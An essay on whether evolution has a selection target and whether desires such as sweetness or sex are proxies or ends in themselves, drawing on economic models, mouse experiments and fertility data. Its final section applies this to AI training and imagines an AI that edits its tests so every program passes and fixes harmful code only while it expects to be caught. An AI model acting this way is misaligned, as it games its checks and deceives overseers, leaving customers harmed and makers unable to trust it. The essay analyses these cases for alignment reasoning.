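In 2023, Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, proposed that selection has a different target. She begins with the familiar complaint that if people cared about spreading their genes, an age as rich as ours would be full of families with fifty children. But she thinks natural selection in its broadest sense favours anything that tends to exist, whether because it readily comes into being, lasts a long time or gets copied. Examples include genes, memorable ideas, easily copied tools and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. By this standard, selection shaped us to exist, and humanity could be doing astonishingly well. It may spread to other stars, though Grace also sees a large chance that it will destroy itself first.

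A commenter objects that selection favours relative success, even in individuals who are driving their own group to extinction. Suppose a population has 50 carriers of version A of a gene and 50 carriers of version B, and offspring inherit their parents' version. A carriers leave an average of 0.9 surviving offspring each, and B carriers leave 0.6. The next generation has 45 A carriers and 30 B carriers, so A's share has risen from 50 to 60 per cent while the population has shrunk by a quarter. If these rates continue, almost all of the population will carry A by the time it dies out.

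The commenter adds that the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next, has no term for total existence, because it uses each individual's fitness relative to the average. The fruit flies whose X chromosome destroys sperm carrying a Y are an extreme case. If selection spread that chromosome to every male, no more sons would be born.

The effects of chance on long-run survival give Grace's view some support. *Fruit of Preterition* argues that, over long periods, selection can favour steady lineages over ones that grow fast but run a high risk of extinction. Suppose one lineage grows by 10 per cent every year, while another triples in good years and loses 80 per cent of its members in bad ones. If each starts with 1,000 members, then after ten good years and ten bad ones the steady lineage has about 6,700 and the other has about six.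 The steady lineage wins by outnumbering its rival, so the example doesn't show that selection would protect a species whose members were all adopting the same ruinous trait.

*Does natural selection, in general, really go by inclusive relative reproductive fitness?* argues that relative success is the target of selection only in sexual species, where a gene spreads by increasing its share of the species' descendants and the species' overall rate of reproduction doesn't matter. If that is right, Grace may have a stronger case about bacteria that divide without mating. But humans are a sexual species, so the commenter's objection still applies to them.

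Comparing whole species also requires choosing a measure of success. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, the blogger tailcalled first counts individuals, which puts the ocean bacterium *Pelagibacter communis* ahead with about 10^28 members. Trees probably lead by living mass, and algae and grasses by the energy that flows through them. A reader suggests the energy a species controls, which favours humans because we burn fuel and run power stations. Nothing about natural selection makes one of these measures the right one. In the comments, Sotala calls it something of a category mistake to ask about the inclusive fitness of a species, since biologists usually assign fitness to genotypes or traits within a species.

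Two more objections to Grace concern what a good score would prove. The first is that creatures with almost any aims would benefit from surviving and gaining resources, so humanity could spread to other stars without having inherited any particular commitment to what selection favors. The second is that her target may be too easy to hit. One commenter observes that every process eventually ends in a burnt-out universe, which is very persistent, so on a broad enough reading almost nothing could miss it.

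### Targets that fit the same past

Another commenter on Grace's proposal doubts that there is a right answer. Every gene that selection has favoured in animals was made of DNA. Suppose people one day replace their DNA with an artificial material that does the same job. If selection's target was copying DNA, those people will have failed completely, but if it was copying hereditary information in any material, they may succeed. Both descriptions fit everything that has happened so far and differ only on the new case. The same problem arises for the parents Soares describes, whose children leave their genomes behind and move into silicon.

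Experiments can't resolve this the way they resolve other questions about correlated traits. Sober explains that when two genes always occur together, biologists can disable each one separately, then both, and see which affects survival and reproduction. They could also build an organism with artificial genes and see whether it reproduced. But even if it did, they would still have to decide whether this was the kind of success that selection had been favouring.

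*Does teleology hang on in Venice*, a reply to Fodor, makes the more sweeping claim that we can say a trait or gene spread through selection, but anything more is about us and how we describe the process. That goes too far for calories and redness, but is much more plausible for DNA and its possible replacements.

The verdict on human desires therefore depends on which target we name. Take a couple who use contraception and never have children:

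| Target | Does their sexual desire still serve it? |
|---|---|
| Having sex | Yes |
| Satisfying a mixture of evolved desires | Yes, as one desire among several |
| Increasing their genes' share of the next generation | No, unless it somehow leads them to help relatives reproduce |
| The continued existence of humanity | One couple makes almost no difference |

The verdict on diet soda can change again if we judge her desire by a more distant target, such as offspring. Suppose drinking soda without sugar keeps the woman healthy enough to have a child she would not otherwise have had. Her taste for sweetness then did not get her calories, but it helped produce the offspring that calories were supposed to lead to.

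## Why selection would reward food and sex rather than offspring

People want many things besides offspring, which needs explaining if selection favours desires because they lead to offspring. Several economists have built models to explain why a creature that wanted only offspring, and ate and mated purely as a means to them, would usually leave no more descendants than one that enjoys a good meal for its own sake. In these models, a liking for food makes up for something the organism doesn't know, so they give a fairly exact account of what it means for a desire to stand in for fitness.

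### Natural selection as a principal

In 1994 the economist Ken Binmore compared natural selection to a principal, the economic term for a party that has to act through someone else, called its agent. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate the idea with the owner of a firm and her manager. The manager knows how the business runs from day to day and how hard he works, but the owner sees only the profits, so she writes a contract that gives him a reason to raise them. The principal's task is to find the scheme that "minimizes the distortions resulting from having to delegate to the agents" (Binmore, quoted in Price and Jones, 2020, *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*). In the evolutionary version, selection is the principal, the organism is the agent, and the organism's desires are the contract.

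Learning and selection each supply information that the other can't. A forager can see which trees are in fruit this week, but selection could not have built that knowledge into her, because it changes too quickly. She can't, however, find out in one lifetime how a varied diet affects the number of her surviving children. Her inherited tastes in effect reflect the results across thousands of her ancestors, since those with more useful tastes left more descendants.

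Robson and Robalino model this with a forager who divides her time among several foods and chooses where to look for each. If the chance of finding each food in each place had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have fixed her whole routine. If the chances keep changing but she can observe them, she does best with a utility function, a rule that scores each mixture of foods by how much it usually contributes to offspring. She then works out for herself where to find the foods.

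Price and Jones draw three reasons from the literature why organisms care about things like food rather than fitness itself. Selection takes longer than any one life, organisms keep meeting situations that selection could not have prepared them for, and gathering and processing information takes resources.

### Why the forager can't just count her children

Robson and Robalino show why noticing which foods led to more children would be a poor substitute for the forager's built-in tastes. Suppose option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has the reverse probabilities. A learner tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. She commits to B, the worse option, a third of the time.

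An organism born preferring A averages 5/3 offspring from the option it commits to, and the learner averages 14/9. This advantage of about 7 per cent per generation would double the number of A-lovers relative to learners in about ten generations.

Food is much easier to learn about because meals are frequent. In an experiment that Robson describes in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), great tits chose between two sources with unknown chances of a reward, and came within 5 per cent of the best possible total. Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) analyses such choices, known as bandit problems, in which an organism doesn't know what each option tends to yield but can try them many times. Robson proves that if the organism's utility function matches the rate at which consumption produces expected offspring, a simple rule of thumb leads to the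 best result, and the organism doesn't need any beliefs about probabilities.

Suppose one valley yields 4 units of food every day, while another yields 10 on half the days and nothing on the rest. The second valley yields more food on average. But if the rate of offspring rises with the square root of food, the average rate is 2 in the first valley and only about 1.58 in the second. A forager whose satisfaction also follows the square root could try both valleys for a while and settle where she had been more satisfied on average. In the long run, this would lead her to the valley where she would have more offspring, even if she never thought about children.

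Robson also proves the converse, that any rule that gives the best result whatever the options yield must produce the same choices as an organism with exactly this utility function. This proof is about choices, so it doesn't show that the organism feels anything.

Van Hateren (2015), in *Extensive fitness and human cooperation*, proposes that organisms can track their own fitness through an internal estimate spread throughout their physiology, and that they vary their behaviour more when the estimate is low. In his simulations, populations that do this outcompete populations whose variability is fixed. But the estimate isn't deliberate, and it would have to rely on indicators the body can detect, such as nutrients. Sweetness could still be one, so his proposal doesn't remove the need for proxies for fitness.

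### Liking as a correction for misjudgment

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give a different explanation, which works even if the organism does want offspring. In their model, an organism makes a single decision, such as whether to eat. It survives long enough to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't. It sees only a signal about each probability, and it has to convert every signal into an estimate by the same rule, however reliable the source. Surviving to reproduce gives it a utility of 1, and eating gives it an extra utility, y, which selection can adjust. The organism eats if y plus its estimate of p is greater than its estimate of q.

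It can be proved that the best strength of liking for eating, y, is zero only if the organism is right, on average, in the cases where it thinks eating and not eating are equally good. If eating is actually better on average in those cases, selection favours a liking for it. Mistakes in other cases don't matter, because a slightly stronger liking changes the decision only when the organism is almost indifferent.

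In one of their examples, the organism knows p, its chance of success if it eats, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its chance of success without eating is always 1/3, but its signal about this is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best value of y, its liking for food, is 1/3. Under these assumptions, the organism succeeds 50 per cent of the time with no liking for food and about 52.5 per cent with the best one. Perfect judgment would raise this to about 55.6 per cent, so the liking recovers a little under half of what the organism loses through ignorance.

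Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection adjusts tastes rather than improving the organism's judgment because tastes are far easier to change. If animals that like carrots slightly more leave more descendants, the taste spreads, however complicated the reasons carrots are good for them. Evolving a brain with built-in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take vastly more trial and error. Similarly, mutation can strengthen a sexual urge more easily than it can produce an animal that knows that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a birth.

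This also helps explain why people want some things for their own sake and not others. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it will court as a means, without needing a separate liking for courtship. On this account, selection has to supply a desire only where the organism doesn't understand the consequences of its behavior.

Their explanation of fear uses the same reasoning. Suppose that one trip in a thousand through a snake-infested swamp ends in a fatal bite and the rest are uneventful, while a poisonous mushroom kills two in every thousand people who eat it and makes the others ill. Most people who eat the mushroom survive and learn to avoid it, but someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no warning before the bite that kills her. Selection should therefore make people more afraid of snakes than of mushrooms, even though the mushroom is twice as deadly.

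### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit of sweet food in the ancestral environment had an average of 2, in some unit of reproductive success, and a variance of 1 across occasions. Each time a forager finds sweet food, she estimates its benefit as s, with an error that averages zero and has a variance of 4. We'll assume that the benefit and the error are both normally distributed.

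The best estimate combines the two sources and weights each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The ancestral average has a precision of 1 and her own estimate has a precision of 1/4, so they get 80 per cent and 20 per cent of the weight:

best estimate = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × s = 1.6 + 0.2s

Suppose the fruit is up a tree, and the effort of climbing subtracts 1 from its value. If the forager thinks the fruit is slightly harmful (s = −1), the best estimate of its value is still 1.4, so she should climb. If she thinks it is very good (s = 5), the best estimate is 2.6, so she shouldn't climb a tree where the effort subtracts 3. In both cases, she would choose wrongly if she relied only on her own estimate.

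Suppose she cannot store the ancestral average. She can still make the same choices if she gives her own estimate a weight of 0.2 and has a fixed liking for sweet food, worth 1.6, that supplies the missing information.

How strong the liking should be depends on how good her own information is, as well as on how nourishing the food is:

| Variance of the error in her own estimate | Best estimate | Fixed liking |
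|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | 0 |
| 1 | 1 + 0.5s | 1 |
| 4 | 1.6 + 0.2s | 1.6 |
| 9 | 1.8 + 0.1s | 1.8 |

The food has an average benefit of 2 in every row. A forager who could judge its benefit perfectly would need no liking for it, and the worse her judgment, the stronger the liking should be. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't choose to go without blinking for more than a few seconds, since our ancestors can hardly ever have had reliable evidence that not blinking was a good idea.

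A liking is therefore an unusual proxy. The strength of a liking for a food makes up for the part of the food's benefit that the organism would otherwise miss, so it doesn't track the total benefit the way a step counter is meant to track how much a walker does for his health. Samuelson and Swinkels write that such utilities can be "a better or worse proxy for what really counts", depending on the setting.

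Suppose the forager's descendant finds a drink with a calorie-free sweetener. Its benefit is 0 and she correctly estimates it at 0, but she still likes sweetness, so the drink is worth 1.6 to her. If it were free, she would turn it down only if she thought it did her more than 8 units of harm.

An organism that had stored the ancestral average as a belief could lose interest in diet soda after learning that it has no calories, because the average came from sweet food that did. An organism that simply likes sweetness has no such belief to discard, so it would still buy the soda knowing this. Both would have made the same choices in the ancestral environment.

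### A proxy in the explanation, an end in the utility function

In the preliminary draft *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why people desire food as an end and not only as a means. They consider an organism born with all the knowledge that selection could give it, which would need to want only offspring, and one with a fixed response to every possible situation, which would never need to draw conclusions from evidence. They reject both as unrealistic for humans. In the case they think most realistic, the organism knows only its local conditions, and its utility function doesn't change with those conditions.

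They prove, under certain assumptions, that in this case the organism makes the best choice if its utility is the number of its offspring plus a separate term for the action itself. Suppose it has to decide how much to eat, and its fitness falls with the square of the difference between what it eats and the right amount. Ancestral experience points to 2 units and its own evidence points to 7. If ancestral experience should again get 80 per cent of the weight, the best choice is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3. The organism will choose 3 if it dislikes eating more or less than 2 units and gives this dislike four times the weight it gives to fitness.

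The models therefore formalize the view that a desire can be both a proxy for fitness and a terminal value. The liking for food spread because it led to offspring, but it enters the utility function separately from offspring. In the worked example, it persists even after the drinker learns that the drink has no calories.

The models don't settle whether people also want offspring. Rayo and Robson's formula has a term for offspring, and Samuelson and Swinkels show that an organism that attached no positive utility to success would do worse. A couple who pay for contraception seem to fit this poorly, though a child might take so much of their sleep and money that their other likings outweigh their desire for offspring. In Robson's bandit model, by contrast, the organism can respond to consumption alone. Rayo and Robson also point out that their formula isn't unique. Since offspring depend on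 the action and the circumstances, they could rewrite the utility function using only those without changing the organism's choices.

We therefore can't tell from someone's choices alone which version is in their head. Robson and Robalino think that utility is measurable brain activity that drives choices, rather than just a summary of them. If they are right, neuroscientists might be able to find out which things the brain assigns utility to.

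### Whether the principal is more than a calculating device

The economists who treat selection as a principal don't mean it literally. Price and Jones write that selection "lacks agency" but that it is still useful to treat its results as designed. Rayo and Robson call their model a metaphor for the long-run outcome of an evolutionary process that they don't model.

The principal is a shortcut that saves the modeller from calculating every generation. If utility functions are heritable, and the advantage of the most successful one doesn't depend on how common it is, natural selection will make it the most common. Samuelson and Swinkels justify their calculation this way. They add an assumption that ensures there is only one fitness peak, so that a series of small mutations can reach the best values. Their predictions about courtship and snakes follow equally well without a principal.

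The shortcut can also fail when an advantage depends on what the neighbours do. A principal who wanted as many seedlings as possible would not have let trees replace the bushes in Sotala's example.

The models differ on what the principal maximizes. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model it is the probability of success, and in Robson's it is expected offspring. Price and Jones use a lineage's long-run growth rate, which falls when fertility fluctuates, so a steady lineage can overtake one with higher average fertility. We can't observe a preference in selection itself, so we can only work out which lineage will take over and call that its preference.

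The models also leave open whether human desires evolved this way. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary theories, and that taking those ideas seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Rayo and Robson concede that other arrangements could have led to equally good choices, and that humans may have this one by an accident of ancestry. The models answer the original puzzle by showing that selection could favour a liking for food under plausible limits on what organisms can know, but they aren't direct evidence of how any particular human taste evolved.

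The comparison with a firm is weakest when people use it to accuse the soda drinker of cheating. A manager has interests before he signs a contract, and the contract is meant to stop him from pursuing them at the owner's expense. Rayo and Robson note that their problem would make no sense in ordinary economics, partly because the principal shapes what the agent wants. The soda drinker had no earlier interests for her desires to restrain, and if those desires are the contract, she is following it when she drinks the soda.

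## What sweeteners, contraception and family size show about desires

In experiments, mice that can't taste sweetness can still come to prefer sugar, and mice that can taste it come to prefer sugar to a sweetener they initially liked just as much. We wouldn't expect either result if the appetite for sugar relied on sweetness alone as its sign of calories. The economists' models treat a liking for food as a fixed bonus on top of whatever the organism knows, which is too simple for sugar.

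### Sugar that mice cannot taste

Mice that lack the protein TRPM5 can't taste sweetness. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling* (2008), de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues tested whether such mice would come to prefer sugar water anyway. At first the mice didn't prefer it to plain water, while normal mice strongly preferred it. The team then gave the mice sugar water and plain water on alternate days for six days, on different sides of the cage. Scitizen's *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (2008) reports that each session lasted 30 minutes, and that in a final test with plain water in both bottles, the mice drank almost entirely from the side where the sugar had been.

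The team repeated the experiment with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. Normal mice drank plenty of it, but the sweet-blind mice never came to prefer it. According to Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious*, sugar raised dopamine in normal mice, but no more than sucralose did. In sweet-blind mice, only sugar raised it. All the mice had gone without food and water beforehand, which may have affected these responses.

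A later experiment of similar design, reported in *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, suggests how strong the preference is. Sweet-blind mice received sugar on one side and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two groups then chose the sugar side 70 and 79 per cent of the time. A third group, which lacked certain neurons in the hypothalamus, chose it 50 per cent of the time, the level expected by chance.

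De Araujo and colleagues concluded that their mice had come to prefer sugar "based solely on caloric content". But unlike table sugar, sucralose has no calories and doesn't release glucose in the gut. The mice could have been responding to either difference.

### Glucose or calories

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, separated the two. They gave nine normal mice a choice between glucose and acesulfame K, a calorie-free sweetener, at concentrations that mice find equally attractive. At first the mice generally drank from both bottles at a similar rate, but within 48 hours they were drinking almost only from the glucose bottle. Twelve mice from two strains that couldn't taste sweetness made the same switch.

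The team then replaced glucose with MDG, a similar molecule that the body can't use for energy. Five mice came to strongly prefer it to the sweetener. Fructose, which does provide energy, did not create a preference.

| Drink | Activates the gut's glucose pathway | Provides calories | Mice come to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MDG | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fructose | No | Yes | No |
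| Acesulfame K | No | No | No |

The preference therefore depends on a particular kind of molecule. Tan and colleagues traced the signal from a glucose transporter in the intestine, through the vagus nerve, to neurons in the brainstem. When they silenced those neurons in six mice, the mice still preferred both glucose and sweetener to water, but no longer learned to prefer glucose to sweetener. They could also make mice prefer something they had not preferred before by activating the pathway artificially.

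*Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (2022) reports a similar result for fat. Mice initially preferred a sweetener to a fat emulsion, but within 48 hours they drank the emulsion almost exclusively. They also came to prefer fat to sugar with the same number of calories, so a difference in calories can't explain that preference.

These experiments show that the usual account of sweeteners needs correcting. Sweetness and glucose in the gut were both correlated with nourishment in the past. MDG can trigger the gut's response to glucose without supplying calories, roughly as a sweetener triggers the tongue's response to sugar. We could describe the appetite as having two proxies for energy, with the slower response to glucose in the gut partly correcting the faster response to sweetness. We could equally say that mice like sweetness and also come to like whatever delivers glucose. Both descriptions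 predict every result in the table, so the experiments can't determine which is right.

These results do count against the idea that the mice were seeking calories. If they had been, they should have developed a preference for fructose but not for MDG.

The mice may value sweetness for its own sake even though they abandon the sweetener once a better source of glucose is available. Someone who moves from a flat with a view to one with a view and a garden still cares about views. The mice with silenced neurons are more informative. They lacked the signal that would have taught them to prefer glucose but still chose the sweetener over water, so their attraction to sweetness doesn't depend on that signal.

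### What the soda drinker wants

Charles Zuker, who led the research by Tan and colleagues, believes that people have essentially the same pathway, according to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. If he is right, a woman who alternates between regular and diet soda may come to prefer regular even if the two taste equally sweet. We would then have to qualify the claim that diet soda gives her what she wants, because it gives her sweetness but may leave another part of her appetite unsatisfied.

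Even so, it wouldn't follow that she wants glucose in her intestine. She may enjoy regular soda more without knowing why. If a researcher explained the pathway and offered to deliver glucose through a tube while she drank water, she would probably decline, even if her gut sent the same signal. The signal helps explain how she learned to like the soda, but she likes the soda itself. The cause of a desire can therefore differ from its object even when the cause is what she ate last week and has nothing to do with her ancestors.

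Following her appetite could also defeat her own plans. Scitizen mentions research in rats by Swithers and Davidson at Purdue University, which suggests that eating artificially sweetened food may lead to weight gain. If the same were true of people, diet soda would be a bad choice for someone who drinks it to stay slim. It would be bad by her own standard, and she could find this out by weighing herself, without considering how many descendants she has.

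### Sex and the wish for children

Sexual desire seems to have no equivalent of the gut's check on sweetness. Yudkowsky writes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that our brains don't test for "reproductive efficacy" before granting sexual pleasure. A couple can use contraception for twenty years without their bodies learning to prefer sex that might lead to pregnancy. This may be partly because glucose reaches the gut within minutes of a drink, whereas a pregnancy takes weeks to become apparent and follows sex only some of the time.

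In a filmed profile from the publisher Macmillan, Pinker says that his choice not to have children doesn't mean he has risen above human nature. In his view, contraception lets people act on some of their desires without the biological outcomes that were once "the rationale for those desires". Both sides of the dispute about proxies can accept this.

Contraception alone is poor evidence about what people want, though, because most of those who use it also have children or hope to. Sotala, who counts the wish for children as a separate desire from the wish for sex, cites a 2022 survey in which 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. Some of the other 78 per cent may have been undecided, but many people clearly do want children. A couple who use condoms for five years and then stop in order to have a baby have been choosing when to satisfy their desire for children.

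### How people limited families before contraception

Sotala points out that long before modern contraception, foragers limited the size of their families by killing infants or leaving them without care. He quotes several cases from *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Two fieldworkers recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, where women often had brief affairs before a lasting relationship, and 54 of those births (38 per cent) ended in infanticide.

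The same book links family size to how much children demand from their parents and how much they contribute. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp and feed them until well into their teens, so they tend to want few. Farmers can put children to work early and tend to want more. Herding societies, and industrial ones where children did repetitive machine work, also had high fertility. Children in rich countries are also expensive for a long time, which fits Sotala's comparison of modern parents with foragers.

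This evidence undermines the idea that people had as many children as they could until the pill arrived. It doesn't show that earlier parents disregarded fitness, because fewer births can mean more survivors. Suppose a forager with a two-year-old gives birth again. If she tries to raise both children, each has a 35 per cent chance of reaching adulthood, so she can expect 0.7 surviving children. If she abandons the baby, the older child's chance is 80 per cent, so she can expect 0.8. But the book also reports that Ache parents put their own welfare before their children's, which suggests that their children's survival wasn't their only concern.

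Forager populations that lasted for thousands of years must have roughly replaced themselves on average, however small their families were. Many modern populations, by contrast, have fewer than the two or so children per woman needed to replace themselves, although they have far more food and medicine.

### What low birth rates can show

*Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (2026) distinguishes fertility, the number of children people actually have, from fecundity, their biological ability to have them. Fertility has fallen steeply in industrialised countries, but the social and economic causes are hard to separate from the biological ones. The distinction matters here because childlessness caused by infertility is not evidence about whether people still want children.

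Suppose a couple could raise six children, want two and have one. They have five fewer children than they could raise, but they wanted only one of those five. They may not have had that child because they couldn't afford a larger home or started trying too late. Only the four they didn't want are relevant to the claim that their desires have diverged from fitness, and a birth rate doesn't separate those four from the one they wanted.

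Surveys of desired family size can help separate these numbers, but they can't settle the dispute about proxies, because the answers are consistent with both the standard description and its rival. If couples say they want two children, a defender of the standard description will reply that the desire for children is itself a proxy that no longer produces as many descendants as it could. A defender of the rival description will say that the couples just want two children.

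*The sterile society* (Yong, Groome and Tan, 2026) describes modern life in terms of proxies. It proposes the term "hyperselection" for competition so intense that only the strategies that best maximise a proxy survive, while variety disappears. For example, scientists who compete for publications and citations produce many safe, similar papers. The title refers to a world of formulaic songs and interchangeable city centres, not to birth rates. The article mentions reproduction only in passing, as one of the things that the pursuit of comfort, safety or status can undermine, and it presents no new data.

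The idea could still be applied to family size. Yong and colleagues argue that dating platforms encourage people to compare many potential partners by a few visible traits, such as looks and wealth, and that this makes lasting relationships harder to form. If so, some people who want a family may end up without one. They would have reason for regret by their own standards, just as a scientist who cares about discovery can regret a career spent chasing citations. But the article also calls comfort a proxy, and a couple who enjoy their comfortable life and want only one child needn't regret anything, even if comfort used to accompany having more children.

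A companion paper by Yong and other colleagues, *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026), does discuss low fertility. It lists the usual explanations, including the rising cost of raising children, women's education and employment, urbanisation and changing family norms. It also describes a theory that people delay having children when the future is uncertain so that they can first build up skills, status or savings. In familiar conditions the delay would be worthwhile, because these resources would later help them attract a partner and support children. The paper adds that people's plans for children depend on how they are judged and compared with others, and on constraints such as income and housing.

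That addition is testable, because it predicts that of two groups with similar incomes and housing, the one exposed to more intense comparison will plan smaller families. Such a test would show what affects people's plans, but not whether a career is a proxy for anything. Two women might each postpone children for a promotion and never have any. One wanted the promotion so that she could support a family, and she has lost what she was working for. The other wanted the job for its own sake and is content. They look the same in the birth statistics, and only their own accounts of what they wanted distinguish them. Falling fertility therefore doesn't require a proxy explanation, although one would be correct for the first woman.

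### Sperm donation

The commenter who calculated how much fitness an ordinary man could gain by donating sperm had in mind something like a rise from two children to more than 200. A few men may have had that many. BioEdge's *Spreading genes far and wide* describes Jonathan Jacob Meijer, a Dutch musician who may have fathered 200 children, about half of them through clinics. *Ethical sperm donation* lists a man known as "Derek", who fathered about 496 children in England after the Second World War, and another Englishman who claimed 800.

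Such cases are rare partly because many places restrict donation. BioEdge reports that a clinic donor in Germany may not produce more than 15 children. But a father of two who reached that limit would still have 17, an increase of 750 per cent. The rules explain why few men have hundreds of children this way, but not why so few try to have 15.

The more obvious explanation is that donation doesn't give most men what they want from having children. The Practical Ethics blog contrasts a "fitness-maximising sperm donor" with couples who will live with their child and love it. When a couple use donor sperm because the man is infertile, the donor has a genetic child he may never meet, and the infertile man raises a child who carries none of his genes. The infertile man seeks out this arrangement and often pays for it, while clinics have to recruit donors.

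This is strong evidence that most men aren't trying to maximise their genetic success. It also counts against the weaker claim that they want as many genetic children as possible, but not against the view that they want to be fathers for its own sake.

The proxy claim applies even to the wish for children, though that wish seems very close to what selection favoured. Like the desire for sex, it is an evolved desire that can diverge from genetic success. Parents often devote themselves to giving one or two children a good life when they could have raised more. In the past this may have left them more descendants, but where food and medicine are plentiful, it probably leaves them fewer. Adoptive parents satisfy the desire with no genetic connection to the child.

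The two descriptions do lead us to look for different things over long periods. If the desire to have children is partly inherited, contraception should make that desire more common, because people no longer have large families just by wanting sex. Suppose 10 per cent of a population strongly want children and average 2.2 each, everyone else averages 1.5, and children always take after their parents in this. After five generations, about 43 per cent would strongly want children. Real inheritance is much less exact, so the change would be slower. Treating reproduction as selection's as-if goal helps us predict this shift, but not what a particular couple will do.

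### Competing desires

People now satisfy some of their desires far more than they once did. According to Tan and colleagues, the average American ate less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and now eats more than 100. That is over 120 grams a day, or roughly 500 calories. Yet many people limit their sugar, as the soda drinker does, and turn down sweet things they would enjoy and could easily afford.

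Someone who cuts down on sugar usually wants to avoid illness, look a certain way or keep his teeth, and these aims compete with his taste for sweetness. They often happen to be good for fitness too, because a healthy person can generally have and support more children, but that doesn't make his restraint a return to what selection favoured. To tell whether health or fitness matters to him, we need cases where better health would barely increase his fitness. A childless man of seventy with no close relatives may give up sugar after a diagnosis of diabetes. This will do almost nothing to spread his genes, but he has as much reason as anyone to protect his eyesight.

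Restraint can also reduce fitness. A young woman may diet so strictly for a sport that she stops ovulating, and she may knowingly carry on because she cares more about the sport. She has restrained her appetite for food far more than the soda drinker has, and if she keeps it up she will have no children.

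## What each view implies for an AI with approximate values

The athlete's strict diet is an error only if we judge her by how many descendants she leaves, not by her own standards. People who say that an AI's values contain errors could likewise be judging by the AI's own standards or by someone else's. How we should expect the AI to respond to an error depends on whose standards they are using.

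### Two meanings of "error" in an AI's values

Suppose a company wants software that works. It trains an AI to write programs and rewards it whenever a program passes a set of tests. The tests are the company's proxy for working software, because nobody can check how a program will behave in every situation. One day the AI notices that a program it has written passes every test but deletes customers' files at the end of each month. What it does next depends on what it came to want during training. (An AI "wants" something here if it reliably does what it expects to bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything.)

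If the AI wants working software and uses the tests to gauge whether the program works, it has made an error by its own standards and has a reason to fix the program. It resembles the woman who used her appetite to gauge her health.

If the AI wants programs to pass the tests for its own sake, the deleted files give it no reason to change anything. Only the company has reason to object, because it wanted something else. This AI is like the soda drinker, who drinks her soda knowing that it has no calories.

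If this AI edits the tests so that every program passes, it has only found an easier way to get what it wants. Its makers will say that it exploited a flaw in their scheme, as officials in Hanoi could say of the people who farmed rats. But the AI isn't exploiting an error in its own values, because they contain no error by its own standards.

The company still has a serious complaint, because its customers have lost their files and the company, unlike natural selection, had intentions that could be betrayed.

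An AI might also want to do whatever its makers intend. Anything they didn't intend would then be an error by its own standards, and it would fix the program as soon as it understood what they meant. An AI that only wanted to pass tests might also fix the program to avoid being retrained, but only as long as it expected the company to find out if it didn't.

### The argument from evolution without "proxy" or "intent"

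*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* gives a compact version of the usual argument. In the one case we know of where a process created general intelligence, the process and the intelligence had different targets. Sotala's post about the moths, which also has the title *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, rejects the premise that evolution optimised humans for fitness as technically incorrect shorthand. But the argument works without that premise:

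1. Genes spread according to how successfully they replicate, and this process built human minds.
2. Human minds don't pursue the replication of their genes.
3. So a process that keeps whatever does well by one criterion can build a mind that doesn't pursue that criterion.
4. Training also keeps whatever does well by a criterion, so it may build an AI that doesn't pursue that criterion.

This version makes the point that Yudkowsky and Soares need without describing selection as wanting anything or desires as proxies. Yudkowsky has made the same point about AI directly, arguing that training a system hard on an exact measure doesn't give it an internal representation of that measure to pursue in new circumstances.

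The view that human desires are terminal values supports the second step, because people who wanted sex only to have children would be pursuing something close to what selection favoured.

However, the terminal view removes the support for another claim, that an AI will exploit errors in its own values because people exploit errors in theirs.

| Claim about AI | What the human case would have to show | Does it show this if desires are terminal? |
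|---|---|---|
| An AI may not pursue what its training rewarded | People don't pursue fitness | Yes |
| Knowing the training criterion won't tell us what the AI will want | Knowing about selection wouldn't have told us what people like | Largely |
| An AI will exploit errors in its own values | People who use contraception or sweeteners act against their own values | No |
| An AI's unintended desires will harm its makers | Selection loses something when people use contraception | No |

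The last claim could still be true, but only facts about AI systems and the people who use them could support it.

The fourth step is only that training "may" build such an AI, because a single case can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. Soares makes a stronger prediction, the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will improve suddenly and carry over to many new tasks, while its good behaviour will prove shallow and fail to carry over. Most objections to the comparison with evolution are about whether the human case supports a prediction this strong.

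### How far training resembles selection

Developers can reward an AI for the same thing throughout training, as AlphaGo's developers did with winning, whereas people never had surviving offspring as their only explicit goal. Sotala concludes that we should expect an AI trained for one explicit goal from the beginning to be much more reliably aligned with that goal than people are with fitness.

Leogao replies that the argument doesn't depend on whether the criterion stays the same. Leogao doubts that AlphaGo reasons from an abstract wish to win, and predicts that it has a collection of separate drives for different situations in Go, though researchers would need better tools for looking inside such systems to check. If that prediction is right, even a constant criterion produced a mixture of drives.

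A constant criterion also can't distinguish between desires that lead to the same behaviour in training. As long as the programs that pass the company's tests are the ones that work, an AI that wants working software and an AI that wants to pass tests get the same reward. The company could keep the same tests for ten years without learning which AI it has.

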